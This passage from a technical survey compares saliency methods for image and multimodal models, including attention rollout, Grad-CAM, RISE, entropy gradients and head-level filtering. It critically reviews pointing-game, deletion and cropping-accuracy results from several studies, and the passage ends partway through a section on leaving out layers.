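Black or blurred squares produce screens that can never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by using a version of the games in which they could move objects and change the displayed score, so every altered screen was a valid game screen. They trained convolutional agents and computed three kinds of map, based on gradients, on blurring parts of the screen, and on hiding objects.

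In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. When the agent had opened a tunnel through the bricks, the tunnel was bright on the map, which fits the popular claim that such agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about as bright after the move, but its brightness depended heavily on its position.

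In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes affected how well the agent played, but the brightness of the score on the map followed nearly the same course each time. The correlation between the shift in brightness and the shift in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

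They had also noticed that enemies near the player seemed brighter. When they moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and brightness was close to zero.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their results don't show that the maps were unfaithful. In Amidar, the map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score affected the agent's play, but it didn't show how the agent used the score. In Breakout, the map may have correctly reflected an agent that had memorized one situation, and the mistake was to describe the agent as aiming at tunnels.

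For a driving model, the corresponding test would be to move the bush in Kim and Canny's example to another part of the road scene, or replace it with a sign, and record the steering. This requires a simulator or realistic image editing, and someone has to decide in advance which objects to change. Hiding patches works on any photograph and doesn't require a simulator, realistic editing or a prior choice of objects.

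### Pointing and overlap scores

Many papers also compare maps with boxes or outlines drawn by people. In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its highest point lies inside the box around the object, and the score is the share of hits. Overlap scores compare a thresholded map with the whole outlined area.

Pointing and overlap scores measure a map's agreement with a human outline, which is a form of plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues explain why this differs from faithfulness. If a classifier recognizes cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road and loses points, while a map that highlights only the car gets a full score. The scores match faithfulness only if the model relied on the object, which is usually what people use the map to find out.

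Englebert and colleagues found that the deletion test and the pointing game can rank maps differently. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score on one vision transformer (0.06, where lower is better), but its highest point hit the object in only 63% of images. A hybrid map called BT-H hit the object in 86%, but its deletion score was 0.12. On another transformer, DeiT, Integrated Gradients hit the object in 30% of images. The pointing game uses only a map's highest point, so one stray bright pixel in a noisy gradient map can turn a hit into a miss.

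Large objects make the pointing game easy, because a random point will hit a box that covers half of the image half the time. Englebert and colleagues therefore excluded images with boxes covering more than half of the area, which removed 2,892 of their 5,000 images.

Outlines drawn by people can help test whether a map is faithful to the model if the experimenter controls what the model can use. In the pictures with a digit and a shape, only one object determined the label, so a model that answered accurately must have relied on that object. A map that highlighted the other object would be wrong about the model. The outline still doesn't show which part of the object the model used.

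## Results of comparing attention maps with gradient maps

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared attention maps with gradient maps on photographs, medical images, factory inspections and questions about pictures. Each type of map does better in some comparisons, and the result often depends on the measure, the model or the fill used to replace removed parts of the image.

### Pointing at objects in photographs

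In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published the broadest comparison, which applied 13 methods to eight networks using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Each map explained the class the network predicted. The table shows the pointing-game scores for ViT-B/16, the Base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches.

| Method | Source of the values | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
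| Grad-CAM | Gradients and token features | 0.93 |
| LIME | Masked images | 0.87 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance passed back through attention | 0.83 |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.64 |
| Rollout | Attention | 0.64 |
| Random point | – | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Gradients and token features | 0.49 |

A random point does so well because the boxes cover 59% of the average image. Rollout barely beats it, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients don't beat it by much either, so the result favours Grad-CAM more than gradient methods in general.

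The box also inflates Grad-CAM's score, because a smooth blob near the middle of the picture nearly always peaks inside a large central box, even if much of the blob lies outside the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin, MaxViT and MobileViT. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total value within the exact outline of the object, where an even map would score 0.18. The three perfect scores fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, but Grad-CAM kept a clear lead on ViT-B/16, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.40 for VarGrad and SmoothGrad.

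They didn't compute this share for rollout, but we can estimate its upper limit from how concentrated the maps were. They measured this with a version of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even map and close to 1 if a single point holds everything. Rollout scored 0.126 and Grad-CAM 0.706. The share of a map inside an outline can exceed the outline's share of the image by at most the Gini coefficient, so rollout could have averaged at most about 0.31 on the same maps.

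The benchmark applied rollout only to ViT-B/16, the one network with a class token that attends to the whole image. Of the others, PVT-v2 has patches attend to a reduced version of the grid, MaxViT alternates between attention within local blocks and attention across a sparse grid, and MobileViT combines attention with convolutions. The benchmark therefore compares gradient methods with each other in eight models, but with rollout in only one.

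Gradient methods also did well on some networks and badly on others. Grad-CAM's share of hits fell to 0.70 and 0.55 on the two EfficientViT models. Grad-CAM++, which weights locations by a ratio of higher-order derivatives, fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the ratio's denominator, which can approach zero when every patch attends to every other. The rankings of methods on any two networks correlated at 0.35 on average, where 1 would mean the same order.

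### Pretraining and datasets in medical imaging

Grad-CAM did much worse on the same type of transformer in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025). Chung, Won and colleagues compared it with last-layer attention and with Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, which combines gradients with relevance. They used four two-class tasks: polyps in the colon (CP-Child), breast tumours (DUKE), inflammation of the oesophagus (Kvasir) and abnormalities in bone X-rays (MURA). For each task, they trained one ViT-B/16 from random weights and three from weights pretrained on ImageNet, one each with labels, DINO and MAE. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images per dataset.

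Each cell gives the share of hits in the pointing game for Grad-CAM, attention and the Chefer method, in that order.

| Dataset | Random weights | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Child | 0.64 / 0.96 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.96 / 0.98 |
| DUKE | 0.04 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.12 / 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Kvasir | 0.88 / 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.82 / 0.80 |
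| MURA | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.56 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.30 / 0.76 / 0.68 |

Attention maps do better than the Chefer method in ten of the 16 cases, worse in four, and equally well in two. On polyps, attention maps do better with random weights, but the Chefer method does better with every kind of pretraining. On breast tumours, attention maps do at least as well as the Chefer method for every model. Many of the differences are small, though, and with 50 images a difference of 0.02 corresponds to a single image.

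The Chefer method does better on a different measure of the same maps. Chung and colleagues kept the top 5% of values, drew the tightest box around them, and measured its overlap with the expert's box. The Chefer method had the highest average overlap for all 12 pretrained models. Attention scored highest for only two models, both trained from random weights. A likely reason for the difference between the measures is that the top 5% is only about ten patches, so one stray patch can stretch the box across the image without affecting the highest point.

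Grad-CAM's poor result may be partly due to the version used. Chung and colleagues applied it to the final self-attention layer, following Chefer and colleagues, whereas Nishankar and colleagues used the tokens entering the last block. The two studies also used different images, so they can't show how much the choice of version mattered.

High scores in this study also don't show that a map is faithful. On Kvasir, the model trained from random weights was right only 69% of the time, yet its attention hit the box in 98% of the images. The pretrained models were right about 85% of the time but had fewer hits. Chung and colleagues note that the boxes in Kvasir and MURA are often large and include healthy tissue, and warn that a model may rely on something other than the disease.

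### Stability and faithfulness correlation

Nishankar and colleagues measured stability on ViT-B/16 by altering each image slightly three times and recording the largest change in its map. Rollout was the most stable, with a score of 0.090, compared with 0.70 for SmoothGrad, 1.94 for Grad-CAM and 2.69 for the plain gradient (lower is more stable). Grad-CAM's score is uncertain because a second implementation gave only 0.27 on 100 images, though that is still less stable than rollout.

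But a map that never changed would get a perfect score of zero, and rollout's maps were nearly uniform. Rollout's stability is useful only if its maps also contain information about the prediction, and its pointing score is little evidence that they do.

The benchmark's faithfulness correlation didn't separate the methods. It was measured by hiding 224 random pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and the average scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.09. A Friedman test, which compares the methods' ranks across networks, gave p = 0.57, meaning that if all the methods were equally good, differences at least this large would occur 57% of the time. The Friedman test covered only the 11 methods that run on every network, which excludes rollout and AttnLRP.

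The settings probably explain much of this result. Each trial hid only 0.4% of the pixels, scattered over the image, which may have little effect on the output. The scores of single images also look like chance. Nishankar and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 between images, and correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23.

Averaging over 1,000 images should reduce that noise to about 0.007, but many of the averages are further from zero than that, possibly because some cover fewer images. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02, as expected with 50 images but very unlikely with 1,000. If these scores do come from only 50 images, small differences between methods on those networks mean little.

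Another measure, the faithfulness estimate, is calculated by hiding 448 pixels at a time and comparing their map values with the change in output. On ViT-B/16, rollout had the lowest score of all 13 methods, −0.120, compared with 0.013 for Grad-CAM. The differences between methods on this measure were not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and the significance test did not include rollout.

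### Deletion scores on wafer maps

Rollout did much better in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026. The researchers trained classifiers to sort wafer maps, images that show which chips on a silicon wafer failed, into nine classes such as a ring at the edge or a scratch. Their transformer, ViT-Tiny, divided each 64 by 64 image into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The deletion test set pixels to zero, the value that marks the area outside the wafer.

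| Order of removal on ViT-Tiny | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.37 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The deletion scores for rollout and last-layer attention are averages over three training runs, while the other rows appear to come from one run. Rollout scored between 0.19 and 0.22 in each run, so its lead isn't due to one lucky run. Its advantage over last-layer attention suggests that the earlier layers contained useful information, though rollout and last-layer attention scored almost the same in the breast MRI study.

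The Grad-CAM result is much less convincing. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and the example map they show is blank. They call this expected for a network without convolutions, but their choice of layer may explain it. If they used the patch tokens after the last layer, where the gradients are zero, Grad-CAM had no basis for ranking the patches and would score close to random. The audit is therefore good evidence that this model's attention contains information about its predictions, but weak evidence that its gradients don't.

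Grad-CAM also did little better than random on the three other models, where it used a standard layer. It scored 0.44 on Swin (against 0.48 for random orders), 0.49 on a ResNet-18 with added attention modules (against 0.50) and 0.54 on DenseNet121, a convolutional network (against 0.51). Because the images are so small, Swin's last layer has a 2 by 2 grid, so Grad-CAM can distinguish only four large areas. On the two convolutional networks, the maps tended to highlight one quarter of the wafer regardless of where the defect was.

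ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four models, and a weaker model might rely on fewer pixels, which would make its deletion score look better. The researchers checked this with 140 images that all four models classified correctly, and the order of the models stayed the same.

### Scores from RISE

The audit also tested RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method for producing maps, which uses neither attention nor gradients. It draws many random masks on a coarse grid, each leaving about half the cells visible, and enlarges them with soft edges. It multiplies the image by each mask Mᵢ and records the model's confidence f. The value at location λ is

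S(λ) = (1 / Np) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

where N is the number of masks and p is the average mask value. This is roughly the model's average confidence over the masks that leave λ visible. For example, suppose a classifier gives "dog" a confidence of 0.9 whenever one particular cell is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden. That cell gets a value of 0.9. Any other cell gets about 0.5, because the important cell is visible in only half of the masks that show it.

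The audit used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, so it ran the model 4,000 times per image. The table gives deletion scores from one training run per model. MVTec is a collection of photographs of industrial objects and materials, which the models had to classify as good or defective.

| Model and its usual map | Wafers, zero fill | Wafers, blur fill | MVTec, zero fill | RISE, wafers, zero fill | RISE, MVTec, zero fill |
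|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

On the wafer maps with zero fill, RISE beat every other map by a wide margin. It has an advantage in this test because it finds important pixels by multiplying parts of the image by zero, and the test then scores them by setting pixels to zero. RISE might do less well with a different fill, but the study reports no RISE scores with blur.

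### Reversals by fill and dataset

Blurring pixels instead of setting them to zero moved ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM from third place to first and ViT-Tiny with rollout from first to third, just ahead of Swin. The researchers suggest that a compact defect stays visible enough for the classifier after blurring. If so, the test would penalize a map that ranks exactly the defect's pixels first.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the model and the map. ViT-Tiny may be less sensitive to blur than ResNet-18. The study doesn't give random scores with blur, so we can't tell whether 0.69 is good or bad for ViT-Tiny. It also doesn't compare attention with Grad-CAM on the same transformer with blur. The reversal shows that the ranking of these four pairs depends on the fill, but it doesn't show that gradients beat attention when the fill is blur.

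On MVTec, the order changed again. ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM did best and ViT-Tiny with rollout did worst. RISE beat the usual map only for ViT-Tiny. The researchers think this is mainly because the models had been pretrained on ImageNet and the transformer's attention no longer fitted the new task well.

The test itself may also have failed. It gradually blacked out pixels in images of 200 defective products and measured the model's confidence that each product was defective. A product with black holes in it still looks defective, so there is little reason to expect confidence to fall. RISE's score of 0.94 for DenseNet121 means the model's confidence averaged 94% over the whole process, even though the product was completely blacked out by the end. A finer mask grid raised RISE's score for ViT-Tiny from 0.66 to 0.99 on a sample of 50 images. The test didn't include blacking out pixels in random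 order for comparison, so these scores can't show which maps were faithful.

On MVTec, rollout overlapped most with the marked defects, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the Grad-CAM maps. However, it had the worst deletion score of the usual maps.

### The native-readout hypothesis

The researchers used the wafer results to test what they call the native-readout hypothesis. It holds that a method's faithfulness in a given perturbation test is limited by its distance from the mechanism the model uses to decide. They consider Rollout close to that mechanism because it reads the attention weights that carry information to the class token, and Grad-CAM distant because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

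If the hypothesis is correct, Rollout should beat Grad-CAM, and the order of the models should not depend on their accuracy or the training run. A black-box method should reduce the differences between models. Grad-CAM should work well on Swin, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid to the end. The first three predictions held on the wafer maps, where RISE, a black-box method, narrowed the range of deletion scores from 0.22–0.54 to 0.09–0.13.

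That reduction shows that all four models have pixels whose removal quickly changes the prediction, and that Grad-CAM failed to identify them. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM failed because it is distant from the model's mechanism. A 2 by 2 grid or a blank map would produce the same pattern. The researchers didn't really test the prediction about Swin, since they used no attention method on that model and its Grad-CAM maps were barely better than random.

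The result for last-layer attention is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Last-layer attention averages weights that the model used over heads. Rollout is further from the model's computation because it makes assumptions about how the layers combine, yet it did better than last-layer attention. The researchers treat the number of layers as an additional factor. They estimate that it accounts for about 52% of rollout's lead over Grad-CAM on convolutional networks, and that reading attention directly accounts for 42%. But the 42% comes from the comparison with Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, so it means little if those Grad-CAM maps were blank.

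RISE, which doesn't use the model's internals, did best. The researchers reply that their hypothesis is about which method suits which model, not which is best. That is reasonable, but it gives a company little reason to prefer a native method when it can run RISE.

The hypothesis also overstates how much attention weights determine the model's decision. The weights leave out the value vectors and the later steps, which gradients can take into account. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that adding gradients to attention roughly doubled its SaCo score.

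So far, the claim that reading attention directly makes a map more faithful rests mainly on one small transformer, one dataset and one way of filling in removed image regions. A stronger test would use the same transformer to compare rollout, last-layer attention, gradient-weighted attention, and Grad-CAM on the tokens entering the last block. It would repeat the comparison with zeros, blur and dropped tokens, and include a random removal order each time.

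### Choosing where to zoom in

Multimodal language models allow a more practical comparison. If a map shows where the answer to a question is, enlarging that part of the image should help the model answer. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* with LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models from 2023. They gave each model the original image and a crop chosen in one of three ways.

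Relative attention divides the attention each patch gets for the actual question by the attention it gets for a general request to describe the image. This reduces the effect of sinks. If a background patch gets 0.20 for both prompts, its ratio is 1. If a patch containing the answer gets 0.02 for the question and 0.005 for the general request, its ratio is 4. The division can also make noise look important, since a patch that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 also has a ratio of 4.

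Gradient-weighted attention is a hybrid map that weights attention by its gradient, much like Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method. It uses the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely first answer token instead of the gradient of a class score, and it needs no second prompt.

The pure gradient method measures how that log-probability responds to each pixel. Zhang and colleagues found that these gradients were sometimes high in areas of constant colour, such as a blue sky, so they added a mask to remove gradients in those areas. A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine texture, a median filter removes isolated specks, and a threshold at the median turns the result into the mask. The method multiplies the gradients by this mask and averages the result within each patch.

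The filter assumes that a flat area can't contain useful evidence. This is sensible for reading small text, but less so for judging whether the sky is clear. The filter also uses only the image, so edges on the final map may partly come from the photograph. The scores for pure gradients were computed with this filter, so they don't show how unfiltered gradients would perform.

For each map, the procedure slides windows of several sizes over the image and finds the best position for each size. It then chooses the window whose total value stands out most from the totals at neighbouring positions.

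The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and V\*, which asks about small details in large images. For V\*, Zhang and colleagues also split each image into blocks, computed a map for every block and joined the maps. The table gives results with and without this step.

| Model and crop | TextVQA | V\*, split | V\*, not split |
|---|---|---|---|
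| LLaVA-1.5, no crop | 47.80 | 42.41 | 42.41 |
| LLaVA-1.5, relative attention | 55.17 | 62.30 | 47.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5, gradient-weighted attention | 56.06 | 57.07 | 49.74 |
| LLaVA-1.5, pure gradient | 51.67 | 46.07 | 45.03 |
| InstructBLIP, no crop | 33.48 | 35.60 | 35.60 |
| InstructBLIP, relative attention | 45.44 | 42.41 | 38.74 |
| InstructBLIP, gradient-weighted attention | 45.71 | 37.70 | 42.41 |
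| InstructBLIP, pure gradient | 42.23 | 37.17 | 42.41 |

All three methods do better than not cropping the image. On TextVQA, the two methods that use attention are within one point of each other and clearly ahead of pure gradients. On V\*, relative attention does best for both models when the images are split. Without splitting, gradient-weighted attention does best for LLaVA-1.5, and relative attention does worst for InstructBLIP. Splitting the images can therefore change which map is most useful.

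Zhang and colleagues chose the attention layer using a small set of TextVQA questions, which might have given attention an advantage. But averaging all layers instead changed the TextVQA scores by about one point or less.

The maps could also be improved. When Zhang and colleagues cropped images to the annotated answer, LLaVA-1.5 answered about 64% of questions correctly, averaged over small, medium and large answers. The best automatic crop improved accuracy by about half as much as this crop did.

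Answer accuracy measures whether a map finds useful evidence, which is different from faithfulness, or whether the map shows what the model's answer depended on. For example, if the model first answered wrongly because it couldn't read a sign, the best crop shows the sign, even though the first answer may have depended on something else.

### The case for entropy gradients

A different kind of gradient may work better than the one Zhang and colleagues tested. In *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (April 2026), Gröpl, Jung and colleagues argued that attention maps require choosing layers or heads for each model and often highlight the wrong place. Their map shows how strongly changes in each image token affect the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, measured as the entropy of the probabilities of all possible tokens. In one example, the model answered 6 when relative attention highlighted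 the wrong part of a table, and 696 when the entropy gradient highlighted the correct row.

When only two answers are possible, using entropy instead of log probability makes little difference to how the image tokens are ranked. Let z be the difference between the two answers' scores before softmax, and p the probability of the likelier answer. The gradient of the entropy H is −z p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, and the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of z. Both therefore rank the image tokens in the same order unless z is exactly zero. Otherwise, the rankings can differ only when the model considers three or more answers.

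The rest of the method differs more from Zhang and colleagues' procedure. Gröpl and colleagues smooth the map, choose a threshold from the shape of its sorted values, and divide the result into connected regions. They rank the regions by total value, crop several of them, and repeat the process inside the crops until the map's spatial entropy stops falling.

The table compares their method with relative attention, again as a percentage of correct answers.

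| Model and benchmark | No crop | Relative attention | Entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 46.22 | 55.17 | 52.78 |
| LLaVA-1.5, V\* | 46.07 | 47.64 | 56.02 |
| LLaVA-1.6, TextVQA | 65.80 | 68.65 | 67.96 |
| LLaVA-1.6, V\* | 57.59 | 61.78 | 73.30 |

Relative attention scores higher on TextVQA for both models, and entropy gradients score higher on V\*. However, the V\* score for relative attention on LLaVA-1.5 matches the one Zhang and colleagues reported without splitting the images. With splitting, they reported 62.30, which is higher than the entropy gradient's 56.02.

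The results on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, have a similar problem. Gröpl and colleagues list scores for LLaVA-1.5 of 22.32 without a crop, 19.63 with relative attention and 33.70 with entropy gradients. The 19.63 also appears in Zhang and colleagues' paper, which scored the answers with a different formula, so it shouldn't be compared with the other two. In that paper, the score rose from 15.97 to 19.63 with relative attention, so the apparent drop from 22.32 isn't evidence that relative attention does harm.

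Entropy gradients also had the advantage of several crops and repeated zooming, while relative attention had a single crop. A fair comparison of the two maps would use the same cropping procedure for both. Gröpl and colleagues also tested their method on two newer models from 2025, improving the V\* score from 73.30 to 86.91 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 47.64 to 67.53 for InternVL-3.5. Their main results don't include an attention method for either model, so these gains show that the crops helped, but not that gradients led to better crops than attention would have.

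### Winners by measure and conditions

| Best result | Measure | Conditions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, far ahead of rollout | Highest point inside the object's box | ViT-B/16, photographs | Nishankar and colleagues |
| Rollout | Stability | ViT-B/16, with nearly even maps | Nishankar and colleagues |
| No consistent winner | Faithfulness correlation | 11 methods on eight networks, without rollout | Nishankar and colleagues |
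| Attention, in 10 of 16 cases | Highest point inside the disease box | ViT-B/16, four medical datasets | Chung and colleagues |
| Chefer method (hybrid), in 13 of 16 cases | Overlap with the disease box | The same models and images | Chung and colleagues |
| RISE, then rollout | Deletion | ViT-Tiny, wafer maps, zero fill; Grad-CAM maps possibly blank | *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* |
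| Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, ahead of rollout on ViT-Tiny | Deletion | Wafer maps with blur fill, or MVTec with zero fill | *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* |
| Gradient-weighted attention (hybrid), by less than one point | Correct answers after cropping | TextVQA, two models from 2023 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Relative attention | Correct answers after cropping | V\* with split images, the same two models | Zhang and colleagues |
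| Entropy gradient, ahead of relative attention | Correct answers after cropping | V\*, LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, with several crops against one | Gröpl and colleagues |
| Relative attention, ahead of the entropy gradient | Correct answers after cropping | TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 | Gröpl and colleagues |

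## What filtering and thresholding change

Many of the maps in these comparisons were smoothed, masked or thresholded before they were scored. These steps can change a map's score even when the model and the source of the values stay the same. The effect depends on whether the score uses the ranking of the patches or the size of their values.

### Order and size on six patches

In this example with invented numbers, two attention heads give weights to six patches, and an object covers patches A, B and D. The model's confidence in the object's class is 0.90, and the last column shows how much it drops when each patch is removed on its own.

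| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Object | Confidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | yes | 0.30 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.25 | yes | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | no | 0.05 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 | yes | 0.20 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | no | 0.05 |
| F | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | no | 0 |

Removing the patches in the average map's order, from A to F, gives a deletion score of 0.275. Squaring every value on the map wouldn't change this score, because the patches would stay in the same order. But it would raise the energy score (the share of the map's total value inside the object) from 0.75 to 0.89.

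Thresholding the finished map at its mean, 0.167, keeps only A and B and sets the other four patches to zero. The energy score rises to a perfect 1.00. The deletion score now ranges from 0.25 to 0.35, depending on the order in which the software removes the four tied patches. A single threshold on a finished map can affect deletion and insertion scores only by creating ties.

The overlap depends on the threshold. With the threshold at the mean, the mask contains two of the object's three patches and nothing else, so the overlap is 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 adds C and reduces the overlap to 0.50. Lowering it to 0.08 also adds D and raises the overlap to 0.75.

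Filtering each head before combining the heads can change the order of the patches. If each head keeps only the patches above its own mean, head 1 keeps A and B, and head 2 keeps A, B and D. Adding the two masks puts D ahead of C, although C had the higher average. The deletion score falls to between 0.25 and 0.27, again depending on how ties are broken. The filter helps here because D, which only head 2 keeps, belongs to the object. If D had been background, the filter would have moved background up the order.

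### A statistical filter for each head

Ayyar and colleagues use this kind of filter in their Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM), from October 2025. RFEM runs rollout separately for each head, first on head 1 of every layer, then on head 2, and so on. A Base-size transformer gives 12 such maps. In each map, RFEM sets every value of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and the rest to 0. It then adds up the 12 masks, weighting each by the highest value its head had before the cut:

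final map = Σₕ wₕ · maskₕ, where wₕ is the maximum for head h

With the two heads in the example, the weights would be 0.50 and 0.30. Patches A and B would get 0.80, D would get 0.30, and the others would get zero.

Keeping the heads separate prevents a flat head from diluting a sharp one, but it also pairs head 1 in one layer with head 1 in the next. The transformer itself has no such pairing, because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. Renumbering the heads within one layer, along with their output weights, would leave every prediction unchanged but could change the RFEM map.

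The class-specific version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class before the per-head rollout. Its closest unfiltered counterpart is SAW, an earlier method that scales attention by its gradient and then applies ordinary rollout. The table compares the four methods on the MexCulture photographs of Mexican buildings and on 1,000 images from SALICON, for which people moved a mouse to mark where they looked.

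| Measure | Rollout | RFEM | SAW | RFEM-Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MexCulture, deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.296 | 0.282 |
| MexCulture, correlation with gaze | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.489 |
| SALICON, deletion (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.321 |
| SALICON, correlation with pointing | 0.550 | 0.603 | 0.641 | 0.676 |

On MexCulture, RFEM improves the deletion score by 0.022 and the correlation with gaze by 0.040. The reported spread of scores between images is about 0.17, so if all the scores come from the 284 photographs with gaze recordings, each average has a standard error of about 0.01. If the two methods' scores are treated as independent, the gain in correlation is 2.8 times its standard error and the gain in deletion only 1.5 times. An image-by-image comparison would be more sensitive because both methods explained the same images, but Ayyar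 and colleagues don't report one.

On MexCulture, adding gradients improves the deletion score more than adding the filter does. Gradients lower it by 0.049 (from rollout to SAW), and the filter lowers it by another 0.014 (from SAW to RFEM-Class). On SALICON, neither step changes the score by more than 0.002.

The filter improves agreement with people on SALICON, but part of that gain may come from darkening dim areas. Correlation depends on the size of the values, so this can raise it without changing how areas rank. Ayyar and colleagues also report AUC, a rank-based measure that is higher when the places people looked at rank above other places. With RFEM, AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.77 on MexCulture, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 on SALICON.

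Another test, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, measured the gap between the results of removing the least important pixels first and removing the most important first. RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33, while rollout, SAW and Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method scored at most 7.90. AttnLRP scored highest, at 8.69. A map with a single bright blob in the centre scored 1.26 and a random map 0.02, so all of these methods found something that the model used.

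The choice of K also matters. Ayyar and colleagues tried values from −0.5 to 2 on MexCulture, and most measures were best between 0.5 and 1. Results got worse at K = 2, where at most a fifth of a head's values can pass the threshold. They don't state which K they used for the main results. If they chose it from these tests, the MexCulture scores benefit from tuning on the same photographs used to compute them.

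The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of thresholding, because RFEM differs from rollout in two other ways. It keeps the heads separate and weights their maps by their maxima. A test of per-head rollout without thresholding would have separated these effects.

### Removing isolated bright patches

RFEM keeps a patch if its value is high, so it can't remove a background patch that is brighter than the object. Liu and colleagues address this with a filter that uses the neighbouring patches. They compare each value e with those of the eight patches around it:

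e′ = the neighbours' average, if e is more than 10 times the highest neighbour; otherwise e

In the earlier example with 196 patches, one background patch had a weight of 0.20, while its neighbours had weights of about 0.003. The filter replaces that weight with 0.003 because it is about 60 times that of any neighbour. A threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations then finds the ten object patches again.

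The filter keeps two bright patches that touch, because each has a bright neighbour. It also keeps a bright patch that touches the object. In the example, the bright patch has a value of 0.20, which is exactly ten times an object patch's 0.02, not more.

When the model answered again from an image darkened outside the likely evidence, 73.4% of its answers matched the reference exactly. This fell to 70.9% without the neighbourhood filter, which removes isolated patches, and to 68.3% without the Gaussian blur that follows the filter. The filter therefore helps, but less than the blur. As with Zhang and colleagues' crops, better answers don't mean the map is more faithful.

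The filter would delete a true cue that fitted inside one patch. Suppose a distant traffic light covers a single patch with a weight of 0.05, and its neighbours have 0.004. The ratio is 12.5, so the filter replaces the light's weight with 0.004 and the light disappears from the map. If the same light lay across the border between two patches and both received high weights, the filter would keep it. Whether a cue survives can therefore depend on where the patch borders fall.

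The reported gain is little evidence about such cases, because all four sets of questions concern text in documents, receipts, infographics or street scenes, where a line of text usually extends over several patches. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the darkening and the blur but didn't report varying the factor of 10. For a driving model, one would want to test that factor on small, distant objects before using the filter.

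### Leaving out layers

Another kind of filter discards whole layers. In the simplest test of this, Liu and colleagues averaged the attention from different parts of the same models and measured how well it located the evidence that people had marked. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a random patch from the evidence had a higher value than a random patch outside it, where chance is 50%.

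| Model | First half of the layers | All layers | Second half | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 68.2 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 73.1 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.4 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 51.3 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.4 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

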